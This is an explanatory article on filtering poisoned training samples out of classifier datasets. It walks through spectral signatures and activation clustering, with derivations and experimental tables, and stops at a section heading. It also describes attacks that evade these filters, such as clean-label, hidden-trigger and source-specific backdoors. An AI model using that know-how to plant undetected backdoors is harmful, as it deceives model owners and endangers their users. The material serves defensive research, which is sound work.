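# Detecting poisoned training samples by testing each class for a hidden second population

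## Poisoned training data and the idea of two populations in one class

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters a machine-learning model's training examples so that the model behaves in a way its owner did not intend. Some poisoning merely makes the model less accurate. A model with a backdoor works normally on ordinary inputs and misbehaves only when an input carries a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker chose in advance. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the defences by when they act. Some filter suspicious samples out of the training set, others limit the effect of such samples during training, and the rest look for a backdoor in the finished model or for triggers in its inputs.

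When an attacker adds marked examples to one class of a training set, that class contains two populations under a single label, the genuine examples and the planted ones. A family of filters dating from 2018 looks for the second population. If the planted examples differ measurably from the genuine ones, a defender can find and remove them without knowing what the trigger looks like.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

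The usual example is a stop sign with a sticker on it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used 8,612 images of U.S. traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added copies of stop signs with a picture the size of a Post-it note on them, and labelled the copies as speed limits. The networks trained on this data classified more than 90% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the sticker, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. The researchers then stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and a backdoored network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. A buyer who tested such a network on ordinary images would notice little or nothing wrong, because none of those images would include the sticker.

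In this example, stop signs are the source class, speed-limit signs are the target class, and the mislabeled stop signs with stickers are the poisoned samples.

A threat model sets out what the attacker and defender can do. For Gu and colleagues, the attacker is a contractor who trains the network and hands it over finished. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) calls this full control and distinguishes it from partial control, where the attacker supplies some of the data and somebody else does the training. Filtering makes sense only under partial control, because the defender needs the training set to filter it. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) applies the stop-sign example to this setting. The attacker is a dishonest curator, a malicious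 crowd worker or a compromised data source, and can change some samples and their labels but not the training process. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) also assumes that the attacker knows the network's architecture and the training algorithm.

The defender has all the data and can read every activation inside the network. Papers differ on whether the defender also has a trusted clean subset, a small set of examples known to be free of poison. Chen and colleagues present not needing one as an advantage of their method. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) assume one in *Demon in the Variant* and vary its size between 1% and 10% of the training set.

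A person checking the training data would notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit, so some attackers alter only images that already belong to the target class and leave the labels alone. Guo and colleagues call this a clean-label attack. It is harder to carry out, because the network can recognise the altered images by the same features as the rest of the class, without learning the trigger. The difference also matters for a statistical test. Mislabelled poison adds foreign content to the class along with the trigger, such as stop-sign shapes among the speed limits. Correctly labelled poison adds much less foreign content, so the planted samples must differ from the rest of the class mainly because of the attacker's alterations.

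### Why the groups part in representations and not in pixels

A classifying network passes an image through many layers. The second-to-last layer outputs a list of numbers, called the image's representation, which the last layer turns into a score for each class. Tang and colleagues write the whole network as softmax(L(R(x))), where x is the input, R(x) the representation, L the last layer, and softmax a function that converts scores into probabilities. The representations in *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) had 4,096 numbers per image. Studies differ in which layer they use. Tran and colleagues tried several late layers and reported results for the second-to-last block of their network because on average it let them remove the most poison.

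There are two related explanations of why poisoned samples should stand out in a network's activations. Tran and colleagues argue that because the trigger alone is strong evidence for the target label, a network that fits its training data well will amplify it, so that a mark of a few pixels causes a large shift in the activations by the late layers. Chen and colleagues argue that the activations differ because the network relies on different features to reach the same label. It identifies a genuine speed-limit sign by the features of speed-limit signs, but gives a stickered stop sign that label because of the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. Gu and colleagues had already seen something similar in their traffic-sign networks, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present.

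Poisoned images are usually harder to detect from raw pixels than from a network's activations. A sticker changes only a small part of the picture, while clean photographs of the same kind of sign differ in background, lighting and angle. Tran and colleagues applied their test directly to the images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found the signal too weak to detect. Chen and colleagues compared pixels with activations on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned. Splitting each class into two clusters sorted 58.6% of the images correctly when they used raw pixels and 99.97% when they used activations. Calling every image clean would have been right about 90% of the time. With 33% of each class poisoned, clustering the raw digits reached 90.8%, so raw pixels can be enough to detect poison when the images are simple and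 a large share of them are poisoned.

### The statistical notions

A small invented example can introduce the statistics. Suppose each representation has only two numbers, and a class contains 900 genuine samples centred on (0, 0) and 100 poisoned samples centred on (0, 6). Within each group, the two numbers vary independently, with a standard deviation of 10 for the first and 1 for the second.

The mean of the class is the average of its vectors. Here the mean is (0, 0.6), because a tenth of the samples are six units higher than the rest.

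The covariance is a table describing spread around the mean. Its diagonal holds the variance of each number (its average squared deviation from the mean), and the other entries measure how much each pair of numbers rises and falls together. For the genuine samples, the variances are 100 and 1 and the other entries are zero.

A mixture distribution describes data that come from one source with probability 1 − ε and from another with probability ε. Tran and colleagues treat a poisoned class in this way, with D for the clean samples and W for the poisoned ones. If Δ is the difference between the two means, the covariance of the mixture is

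Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms average the spread within the groups. The last term is the extra spread that the poison adds along the line joining the two means. In the invented class, ε is 0.1 and Δ is (0, 6). The second variance therefore grows by 0.1 × 0.9 × 36 = 3.24, from 1 to 4.24, while the first stays at 100.

The principal direction is the direction in which the vectors spread most. In this class it runs along the first number, which has a variance of 100, compared with 4.24 for the second. A defender who looked only along this direction would miss the two groups, because they have the same mean there. Along the second number, their means are six within-group standard deviations apart. This distance between the means, relative to the spread within the groups, is called the separation.

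Whitening rescales the vectors so that a chosen covariance becomes the identity, which gives every direction the same spread. Whitening by the covariance of the genuine samples divides the first number by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The whole class then has variances of 1 and 4.24, and its principal direction points directly toward the poisoned samples. Whitening by the covariance of the whole class would instead make the variance equal in all directions and remove the signal. The defender therefore needs the clean covariance before knowing which samples are clean.

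The Mahalanobis distance of a point from a mean is its distance after whitening, or equivalently, its distance in units of the usual spread in that direction. The point (10, 0) is farther from the genuine mean than (0, 6) in Euclidean distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is 1, while that of (0, 6) is 6.

A likelihood-ratio test compares how well two descriptions fit the same data. For the six values −1, 0, 1, 9, 10 and 11, the best single bell curve is centred on 5, where there are no values. An equal mixture of two narrow curves centred on 0 and 10 gives the data a probability density about 900 times as high. Two curves can always fit at least as well as one, since they can coincide, so the ratio has to exceed some threshold before it counts as evidence of a mixture.

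### Stating the poisoning rate within the class

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. If an attacker adds 250 poisoned images, all with the same label, they make up 0.5% of the data set but about 5% of the samples with that label. Guo and colleagues call the first figure the poisoning ratio and the second the class poisoning ratio.

A test that examines one class at a time depends on the poison's share of that class rather than its share of the whole data set. The poison's contribution in the covariance formula is proportional to ε(1 − ε), so using 0.5% instead of 5% would understate it about ninefold. The gap between the two rates widens with the number of classes. Suppose poison for a single target class makes up 0.5% of a data set whose classes are otherwise equal in size. It would make up about 18% of the target class with 43 classes, the number in the German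 traffic-sign collection that Tang and colleagues used, and about 83% with 1,000 classes. In the 1,000-class case, a defender who always assumed the smaller group was the poison would discard the genuine samples and keep the planted ones.

Even within a class, the percentage of poisoned samples depends on the denominator. Hayase and colleagues divide the number of poisoned samples by the number of clean samples with the target label, so 250 poisoned images count as 5%. The mixture formula defines ε as the poisoned share of all samples with that label, which is 250 out of 5,250, or 4.8%. The difference grows with the amount of poison. For example, 5,000 poisoned images would be 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

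### The common procedure

The defender first trains a network on the suspect data without removing anything. This network may well contain the backdoor, and the defender uses it only to analyze the data. The defender passes every training example through it, stores the representations, groups them by label and computes a statistic for each class. The defender uses that statistic to decide which samples to distrust, removes them and trains a new network on the rest. Chen and colleagues also describe a shortcut, in which the defender relabels the suspect samples with their source class and continues training the old network.

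The methods differ mainly in the statistic they use. Spectral signatures (Tran and colleagues) scores samples along the principal direction of their class. Activation clustering (Chen and colleagues) splits each class into two clusters. SCAn (Tang and colleagues) runs a likelihood-ratio test of one group against two. SPECTRE (Hayase and colleagues) whitens the data with a robust estimate of the clean covariance before scoring samples.

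The procedure has to establish both whether a class is mixed and which of its samples were planted, and answering one question does not answer the other. The clustering algorithm of Chen and colleagues always returns two clusters, whether or not the class is poisoned, so they need a further check on whether either cluster is suspicious. Tran and colleagues remove the same number of high-scoring samples from every label without testing whether the class is mixed. Hayase and colleagues first identify the target class and then score only its samples, while Tang and colleagues primarily test whether the class is contaminated. Wrongly flagging a class leads to the loss of genuine samples, while missing a poisoned class leaves all its poison in the training data.

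Studies often judge a defence by its removal rate, the share of poisoned samples it removes, and its clean loss, the share of clean samples it wrongly removes. Guo and colleagues use the true positive rate, which is the removal rate, and the true negative rate, which is one minus the clean loss. If a defender discards 240 of the 250 poisoned samples in a class and 135 of the 5,000 clean ones, the removal rate is 96% and the clean loss within the class is 2.7%.

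The other two measures apply to the retrained network. The first is its accuracy on ordinary inputs, which should hardly fall. The second is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs from outside the target class that the network still assigns to that class. This rate need not reach zero, since no filter can be expected to bring it below the rate for a network trained on clean data. In one of the pairings that Tran and colleagues tested, such a network put 8% of the marked images into the target class because it sometimes confused the two kinds of animal or object.

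### The assumption in two halves

This approach assumes, first, that an unpoisoned class forms one group. Many classes do not obviously do so. The warning signs that Chen and colleagues used include pedestrian crossings, merging lanes, road dips and traffic lights, so a test could correctly find several groups among them but wrongly attribute those groups to poisoning. When this assumption fails, the defender raises false alarms and loses clean data. Tang and colleagues make a stricter assumption, that the variation inside a class (pose, lighting, expression) follows the same distribution in every class. That is plausible for faces, which all turn and smile in similar ways, but less obviously so for a collection that includes both fish and dogs.

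The other half is that a poisoned class forms two distinguishable groups. When this fails, poisoned samples stay in the training data. There may be too few planted samples, their mean may be too close to that of the genuine samples, or the two groups may differ along a direction that the chosen statistic does not capture, as in the invented class above.

How far an attacker can cause such a failure depends on the threat model. Chen and colleagues argued in 2018 that an attacker who supplies only data would have to make poisoned samples resemble the target class in their activations, whatever architecture and settings the defender chose. They saw no obvious way to do this but called for further work. The next year, Tang and colleagues showed that a source-specific backdoor, which works only on inputs from chosen source classes, achieves much of this through the data alone. The network has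 to use the content of the image as well as the trigger, so the trigger no longer dominates the representation, and poisoned and clean samples overlap when plotted along the first two principal directions. That plot shows only two of hundreds of directions, however, and the defence that Tang and colleagues propose relies on a better-informed test still being able to distinguish the groups.

An attacker who runs the training can go further and directly penalise any difference between poisoned and genuine representations. Guo and colleagues describe a 2020 attack of this kind and note that it belongs to the full-control setting, where the defender has no training set to filter.

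## Spectral signatures on CIFAR-10

The filter that Tran and colleagues published in 2018 scores each training sample by its distance from its class mean along the class's first principal direction, the direction of greatest variance. Poisoned samples that lie far enough from the clean ones can determine this direction, and they then receive the highest scores. The name "spectral signature" refers to the spectrum of the covariance matrix, the list of variances along its principal directions. A distant group of poisoned samples makes the first of these variances unusually large.

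### The algorithm

The defender needs a training set, a network and an upper limit on the amount of poison. In Tran and colleagues' algorithm, this limit is a number of images, written ε. Their proof instead uses ε for the within-class poisoning rate.

After training the network on all the data, the defender takes the n representations of each class and subtracts their average, R̂, from each one. The centred vectors form the rows of a matrix M. A standard computation, the singular value decomposition, finds the unit vector v that makes Mv longest. The squared length of Mv divided by n is the variance of the class along v, so v is the principal direction. Each sample's score is its squared projection on that direction:

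τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)²

The projection has to be squared because the poison can lie on either side of the mean. The defender removes the 1.5ε highest-scoring samples from every class, then trains a new network from a random start on the rest. With a limit of ε = 250 poisoned images, the defender discards 375 images per class, which removes all the poison even if 125 clean images score higher.

### How poison turns the principal direction

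The mixture covariance formula explains why this can work, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Let μ_D and μ_W be the means of the clean and poisoned samples, and let Δ = μ_D − μ_W. The mean of the whole class is

μ_F = (1 − ε)μ_D + εμ_W = μ_D − εΔ

The clean mean therefore lies εΔ from the class mean, and the poisoned mean lies (1 − ε)Δ from it on the other side. The spread around the class mean is Σ_D + ε²ΔΔᵀ for the clean samples and Σ_W + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ for the poisoned samples. Weighting each spread by its group's share of the class gives ΔΔᵀ a coefficient of (1 − ε)ε² + ε(1 − ε)², which simplifies to ε(1 − ε), as in the mixture formula.

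This term contributes a variance of ε(1 − ε)(u · Δ)² along any unit vector u. The contribution is largest when u points along Δ, and it grows with the square of the shift while the spread within the groups stays the same. If the shift is large enough, the direction of greatest variance lies close to Δ.

The score can then identify the poisoned samples because their mean is farther from the class mean than the clean samples' mean is. When 5% of the class is poisoned, it is 19 times as far.

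### Spectral separability and Lemma 3.1

Tran and colleagues call the clean distribution D and the poisoned distribution W ε-spectrally separable if there is a threshold t > 0 such that

Pr_D(|(X − μ_F) · v| > t) < ε and Pr_W(|(X − μ_F) · v| < t) < ε

Less than a fraction ε of the clean samples lie beyond the threshold, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned samples lie within it.

They write that removing the top ε of the samples is then essentially guaranteed to remove all the poison, but the definition alone does not guarantee this. In a class of 10,000 samples of which 500 are poisoned (ε = 5%), nearly 475 of the 9,500 clean samples may lie beyond the threshold and have the highest scores of all. Removing the top 1.5ε, or 750 samples, could then remove those 475 and only about 275 of the poisoned ones. Removing the top 2ε would catch every poisoned sample beyond the threshold.

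Lemma 3.1 states how far apart the means must be. If neither group has a variance greater than σ² in any direction, and ε is below one half, the groups are spectrally separable whenever

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

With σ = 1, a shift of about 11 satisfies the lemma's condition when 5% of the class is poisoned, but at 0.5% the shift must be about 35.

The proof has three steps. As an example, let σ = 1, ε = 5% and ‖Δ‖² = 120, the smallest value the lemma allows.

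The first step shows that v lies close to Δ. The variance along Δ is at least 0.05 × 0.95 × 120 = 5.7, and the variance along v is at least as large because v is the direction of greatest variance. Variance within the groups contributes at most 1, so the shift between their means contributes at least 4.7. Solving 0.0475(v · Δ)² ≥ 4.7 shows that the two means are at least 9.95 apart along v, out of a full distance of 10.95.

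The next step is to set the threshold with Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. Along a given direction, at most σ²/s² of the samples lie more than s from their mean, so for s = 4.47 the share is at most 5%. The clean mean is about 0.50 from the class mean, so at most 5% of the clean samples lie more than 4.97 from the class mean, and this distance is used as the threshold.

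The last step applies the same inequality to the poisoned samples. Their mean is 9.45 from the class mean, so a poisoned sample within the threshold must be at least 4.48 from the poisoned mean. At most 5% of the poisoned samples can be that far from it.

When 500 of 5,500 samples are poisoned, these steps need a constant of about 7 instead of 6. Tran and colleagues call their choice of constants somewhat arbitrary and did not try to optimise them.

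The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Chebyshev's inequality must hold even for distributions with many extreme values, whereas in a normal distribution fewer than one sample in 100,000 lies 4.47 standard deviations from the mean. The lemma also takes σ² from the direction of greatest spread, even if the poison lies in a different direction.

The lemma applies to whole distributions, but a defender has only a sample. Tran and colleagues prove a version for samples, with a constant of 10 in place of 6. It requires a sample size of at least the order of d log n/ε, where d is the length of a representation. Hayase and colleagues used representations with d = 4,096. At a poisoning rate of 5%, d/ε alone is then about 82,000, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 clean images. The bound leaves out a constant factor, so the comparison is rough, but the theorem gives little assurance for a class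 of this size.

Random matrix theory shows, in a simpler model, when a shift is too small for the principal direction to reveal. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) considers data with a variance of 1 in every direction and an extra variance β along one hidden direction. As the data grow, the principal direction of the sample becomes perpendicular to the hidden one if β² is no greater than the ratio of dimensions to samples, a threshold also described in *The Algorithmic Phase Transition in Correlated Spiked Models* (2025). In a poisoned class, β corresponds to ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². With 4,096 dimensions, 5,000 clean samples and 250 poisoned ones, the threshold corresponds to a shift of about 4.4, well below the 11 that the lemma requires. Real representations vary more in some directions than in others, so wider variation among the clean images could still hide a shift above 4.4.

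### The singular values of two poisoned classes

Tran and colleagues used singular values to measure the effect in two classes, one with marked planes labelled as birds and the other with marked cars labelled as cats. The largest singular value is the length of Mv, so it rises with the spread along the principal direction. It rose from 1,194 to 1,613 for the birds and from 1,017 to 1,884 for the cats. The second singular value for the cats rose much less, from 892 to 1,031.

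The cat figures can be used to check the formula and the lemma. Poison moves the class mean by ε‖Δ‖, which was 7.34 for cats. If 500 of the 5,500 images were poisoned, the clean and poisoned means were about 81 apart. Tran and colleagues found that 500 poisoned images were enough for this trigger to work reliably and 250 were not. A count of 250 would also imply more variance than they measured. A gap of 81 adds about 540 to the variance along Δ. The measured variance along the principal direction was about 645, so the poison can account for most of it.

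The clean cat images had a variance of about 207 in their widest direction. For that variance, the lemma requires a shift of about 117, but the actual shift was only 81. The filter still worked, leaving at most four poisoned images in each attack on the cat class with 500 poisoned images.

### Attack success before and after removal

The main experiments used a residual network, a common type of image classifier, and triggers of a single pixel or a small X or L. Tran and colleagues chose four pairs of source and target classes by hand and four at random. They added 250 or 500 triggered images to the target class and measured attack success on 1,000 triggered test images. The table shows results for eight attacks. Its last column is the share of triggered images that a network trained on clean data classified as the target class.

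| Target class | Attack success before → after, 250 poisoned | Poison left | Attack success before → after, 500 poisoned | Poison left | Clean-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% → 2.0% | 57 | 89.8% → 1.5% | 7 | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% → 0.2% | 24 | 92.0% → 0.0% | 0 | 0.1% |
| Dog | 89.8% → 0.0% | 7 | 94.3% → 0.0% | 1 | 0.0% |
| Horse | 99.8% → 1.0% | 0 | 99.8% → 1.2% | 0 | 0.8% |
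| Cat | 98.6% → 8.3% | 0 | 99.1% → 8.2% | 0 | 8.0% |
| Deer | 99.3% → 1.1% | 0 | 99.9% → 1.6% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Frog | 88.8% → 0.1% | 10 | 93.7% → 0.1% | 3 | 0.3% |
| Bird | 97.9% → 0.0% | 0 | 99.3% → 0.5% | 0 | 0.0% |

Across all 18 attacks, the filter removed 97.4% of the poisoned images when each attack used 250 and 99.8% when each used 500. The retrained networks classified between 92.2% and 93.0% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on clean data. Results were similar with VGG, an older type of network, where the filter missed 47 of 9,000 poisoned images. Tran and colleagues tested VGG only with 500 poisoned images per attack, because 250 often failed to install the backdoor.

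The filter worked best on the triggers that the network had learned best. Of the 18 attacks with 250 poisoned images, 12 had succeeded more than 95% of the time before removal, and the filter left at most one poisoned image in each. The other six had succeeded less than 90% of the time, and the filter left between one and 57 images in each. This fits the explanation that the network amplifies a trigger it relies on. It also helps the defender, because the poisoned images that the filter misses tend to be ones the network has hardly used. With 57 poisoned images left in the bird class, the attack succeeded only 2.0% of the time after retraining.

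In the peer reviews published by NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, a reviewer objected that Tran and colleagues describe 250 images as enough for a backdoor in one passage and as too few in another. Both statements are true because they refer to different triggers.

### Why simpler scores did not suffice

Tran and colleagues compared projection on the principal direction with two simpler scores, the length of the vector and its projection on a random direction, using 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images. They computed each score from raw pixels and from representations. Only the projection of the representations on their principal direction clearly separated the clean images from the poisoned ones. The lengths of the representations differed somewhat between the two groups but overlapped heavily.

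Very little of the shift Δ lies along a random direction, typically about ‖Δ‖/√d in d dimensions. For the cats, a shift of 81 would shrink to about 1.3 if the representations had 4,096 dimensions. Length is also a poor guide, because it ignores direction. Poison moved the mean of the cat class by 7.3, but the length of that mean grew only from 89.4 to 89.7 because the movement was almost at right angles to it.

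Training programs often flip and shift images at random, which moves the trigger and could weaken its signal in raw pixels. Tran and colleagues switched this off, but the pixel signal was still too weak. They also tried existing defences designed for poisoning that lowers a model's accuracy, but these did not reliably detect the backdoor samples.

### A class made of cats and dogs

The method relies on poisoned samples lying much farther from the clean samples than the clean samples lie from one another. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class called pets. The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs when they labelled marked cars as pets, but left between zero and six when they labelled marked pets as cars.

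By the covariance formula, the even split between cats and dogs in the merged class adds a quarter of the squared distance between their means to the variance along the line joining them. Poison making up 5% of the class adds only 0.0475 times its squared shift. Ignoring other variation, the poison therefore adds more variance only if its shift is more than about 2.3 times the distance between the cat and dog means. The result suggests that the marked cars were shifted at least that far.

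One of the NIPS reviewers was still unconvinced after the authors' reply. The reviewer argued that a class of dogs can vary widely without containing separate groups, because breeds form a near-continuous range from chihuahuas to Great Danes. The reviewer wanted tests on classes that do contain separate groups, on harmless outliers, and against an attacker who knows about the defence.

### The cost of guessing ε

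The removal budget depends on a number that the attacker knows but the defender does not. Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* that defenders seldom have such prior knowledge and that choosing a suitable threshold without it is almost impossible.

If the defender guesses too low a limit on the number of poisoned images, the filter can leave some in the training set. Suppose the target class contains 250 poisoned images and the defender sets the limit at 80. The filter removes 120 images, 1.5 times the limit, so at least 130 poisoned ones remain. In an experiment by Hayase and colleagues, 125 images marked with a single pixel were enough for an attack success rate of 63%.

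Setting the limit on poisoned images too high makes the filter discard more clean ones. This happens in every class because, as *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out, the method does not identify the target class. With a limit of 250, the filter discards 3,750 CIFAR-10 images in total. If these include all 250 poisoned images, the other 3,500 are clean, a loss of 7%. If there was no poison, the clean loss is 7.5%, and doubling the limit doubles it to 15%.

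Losing this many clean images did not noticeably harm accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has thousands of images per class, but it could matter more in a smaller dataset. The filter removes the images that are most extreme along the principal direction of their class, so the clean images it discards may include rare but genuine examples that the network needs for training.

### Too little poison, and too much

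When few images are poisoned, the principal direction may follow ordinary variation among clean images rather than the poison. Hayase and colleagues later found that the filter completely removed a single-pixel backdoor when 512 or more images were poisoned but failed when 64 to 256 were. They used whitening to amplify the weak signal.

A very large amount of poison causes a different failure. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) recomputed the 2018 score on CIFAR-10 with 1%, 5% and 10% of the whole training set poisoned, all with the same target label, so that poison made up about 9%, 33% and 50% of the target class. The score's AUROC, which is the probability that a random poisoned sample scores higher than a random clean one (0.5 is chance), fell from 0.934 to 0.811 and then to 0.545, even though the backdoor worked on 97.2% of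 triggered images at the highest poisoning rate.

The first part of that fall has little to do with detection. Tamang converted the scores to ranks within each class, and the results are consistent with pooling those ranks across all ten classes. With pooling, even a perfect ranking would reach only about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78 at the three poisoning rates, from lowest to highest, because poisoned samples extend further down the ranks as a class contains more of them. The results at the two lower rates are close to these ceilings, so detection collapses only at the highest rate.

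The derivation above predicts that collapse. When half the class is poisoned, the class mean lies midway between the two groups. Even if the principal direction runs exactly from one group to the other, both groups are equally far from the mean and receive similar scores. The lemma excludes this case by requiring ε to be below one half.

### Correctly labelled poison

Tran and colleagues presented the signature as a barrier to attackers, who would have to find a way to stop training from producing it. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) described a clean-label attack that the filter mostly missed. They slightly altered images of the target class so that the images still looked like that class, but their features in the network resembled those of triggered images from the source class. The trigger never appeared in the training data.

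They tested the filter on ten random pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In each pair they added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones, so 11% of the target class was poisoned. They gave the filter an advantage by specifying which class was poisoned, and flagged the 135 images with the highest scores. These included no poisoned images in eight pairs, and 55 and 8 in the other two. The attack was only partly successful, but still serious. Average accuracy on triggered source images was 43.7%, compared with 98.7% for networks trained without poison.

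Saha and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of separation between the poisoned and clean images. That cannot be the whole explanation, because choosing 135 of the 900 images at random would have found about 15 poisoned ones on average. In eight pairs, all 135 images the filter chose were clean, so the poisoned images must have been less extreme along the principal direction than many of the clean ones.

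The experiment also differed from the one on CIFAR-10 in how the network learned. Saha and colleagues took a network already trained on other data and trained only its last layer, keeping the earlier layers fixed. The representations therefore could not change in response to the poison, whereas Tran and colleagues had attributed the signature to the network learning to amplify the trigger. The failure is strong evidence against using the filter when adapting a pretrained network this way, but weaker evidence about networks trained from scratch.

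## Activation clustering, and classes that have natural subgroups

Spectral signatures rank the samples of a class along one direction. Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues published in the same year, splits each class into two groups, and the defender then decides whether one of them was planted. The defender can make the split without guessing how much poison there is, but interpreting it is harder because a clean class may contain natural subgroups.

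### From activations to two clusters

Activation clustering first groups the activations of the network's last hidden layer by class. Chen and colleagues found that this layer alone gave better detection on MNIST than a combination of layers. Early layers respond to low-level image features, which have little to do with poison and may only add noise.

The next step reduces each list of activations to ten numbers, because distances between points become more alike as the number of dimensions grows, and clustering works poorly on thousands of activations at once. Chen and colleagues found that independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent of one another, worked better than keeping the principal directions. They don't explain why, but one relevant difference is that independent component analysis usually gives every direction the same variance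 first, then looks for directions in which the values least resemble a bell curve. A direction along which the values form two humps is therefore a good candidate even if its original variance was small.

The final step is 2-means clustering. The algorithm places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to minimize the sum of squared distances from the points to their centres.

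This aim determines when 2-means will find the poison. Suppose each of the ten numbers has a variance of 1. Splitting a single bell-shaped group down the middle removes about 64% of the variance in the direction of the split. Separating the poison removes the variance that comes from the distance between the two means. In the invented class from the first section, where 10% of the samples were poisoned and lay six standard deviations from the rest, that share is 3.24 out of 4.24, or 76%, so the best split falls between the genuine and poisoned samples. If only 1% were poisoned, the share would drop to 26%, and 2-means would remove more variance by splitting the genuine samples in half.

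### Deciding whether a cluster is poison

Since 2-means also splits clean classes, Chen and colleagues propose three rules for judging the result.

The simplest rule compares the sizes of the clusters. In the activation clustering experiments, 2-means separated more than 99% of the poisoned samples from the genuine ones, so a class with 15% poison split 15 to 85. Clean classes split more evenly, at worst 30 to 70. A defender who believes an attacker could have poisoned at most a certain share of a class can treat any cluster below that share as poison. But the margin is narrow, and a defender who allowed for 35% would have flagged two of the ten clean classes in the table below.

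Another rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each sample, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b its average distance to the members of the other cluster. The sample's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A sample's silhouette score, s, ranges from −1 to 1, and the score of the whole split is the average over all samples. For example, suppose four points on a line at 0, 1, 9 and 10 are split into {0, 1} and {9, 10}. For the point at 0, the average distance to the rest of its own cluster, a, is 1, and the average distance to the other cluster, b, is 9.5, so s is 8.5/9.5, or 0.89. For the point at 1, a is also 1 and b is 8.5, so s is 0.88. The points at 10 and 9 have the same scores by symmetry, so the average is 0.89.

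If the points are instead at 0, 1, 2 and 3, there is no gap, but splitting them into {0, 1} and {2, 3} still gives scores of 0.60 and 0.33, which average 0.47. A positive score is therefore not evidence of two groups, and the defender needs to know what a single group would score. That score is much lower in ten dimensions, because a cut separates the points in one direction while the other nine add equally to a and b. A single bell-shaped group with the same spread in all ten directions would score roughly 0.06 when cut in half. Chen and colleagues found that their clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11, and suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

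Under the third rule, exclusionary reclassification, the defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the samples left out. The network should still classify genuine speed-limit signs as speed limits, but it should classify stop signs with stickers as stop signs because it wasn't trained on them with the wrong label. The defender then divides the number of samples that keep their label by the number assigned to the most common other class. If 10 images keep the speed-limit label and 450 become stop signs, the score is about 0.02. A score below 1 indicates poison, and the most common other class is then the likely source class.

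### Results on digits, road signs and film reviews

In the MNIST experiment, Chen and colleagues poisoned every digit's class with marked images of the digit before it. The near-perfect sorting described earlier, with 10% of each class poisoned, hardly changed at 15% and 33%. They grouped the LISA road signs into five broad classes and labelled stop signs that had stickers on them as speed limits. The clustering made no errors with 15% or 33% poisoned, but they could not get the backdoor to work at 10% or less. They also added a made-up signature to positive film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and labelled them negative. With 10% of the negative class poisoned, the clustering again made no errors.

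These results are very good, but every class had at least 10% poison. Tran and colleagues had tested spectral signatures on smaller shares of poison, where the calculation above suggests 2-means is most likely to fail.

The next table shows the results of applying the three rules to ten classes, each in a clean and a poisoned version. Poisoned samples made up 15% of most classes, 30% of the warning signs and about 10% of the reviews. The class "7+" combines the digits 7, 8 and 9.

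| Class | Smaller cluster, clean → poisoned | Silhouette score, clean → poisoned | Retraining score, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 47% → 15% | 0.08 → 0.21 | 15.18 → 0.01 |
| Digit 1 | 42% → 15% | 0.11 → 0.33 | 8.92 → 0 |
| Digit 2 | 43% → 15% | 0.08 → 0.10 | 8.35 → 0.01 |
| Digit 3 | 44% → 15% | 0.08 → 0.21 | 6.49 → 0.01 |
| Digit 4 | 30% → 15% | 0.09 → 0.22 | 15.47 → 0 |
| Digit 5 | 37% → 15% | 0.08 → 0.16 | 9.4 → 0 |
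| Digits 7+ | 30% → 15% | 0.11 → 0.15 | 23.74 → 0.01 |
| Speed limits | 37% → 15% | 0.11 → 0.13 | 3.54 → 0.13 |
| Warning signs | 45% → 29% | 0.09 → 0.09 | 5.83 → 0 |
| Negative reviews | 44% → 9% | 0.07 → 0.30 | 315.5 → 0.01 |

Retraining separates the poisoned and clean versions most clearly, with a highest score of 0.13 for a poisoned class and a lowest score of 3.54 for a clean one. Chen and colleagues recommend it over the other rules. The silhouette score separates them much less clearly. A threshold of 0.12 would catch eight of the ten poisoned classes without a false alarm, but nobody could have known to choose that threshold before seeing the table.

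In the warning-sign class, the clustering separated every poisoned image from the genuine ones, but the silhouette score was only 0.09. The poisoned images came from two source classes, stop signs and speed limits, so their cluster was probably spread out, which lowers the score. A defender relying on the silhouette score would have dismissed a correct split.

Chen and colleagues also tested their shortcut of relabelling the poisoned images. On MNIST with 33% poison, training took 14 passes through the relabelled images, compared with 80 passes through the full data to train a new network. On test data that included triggered images, the error rate for each digit fell from between 31% and 35% to at most 1.6%.

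### Classes built from several subgroups

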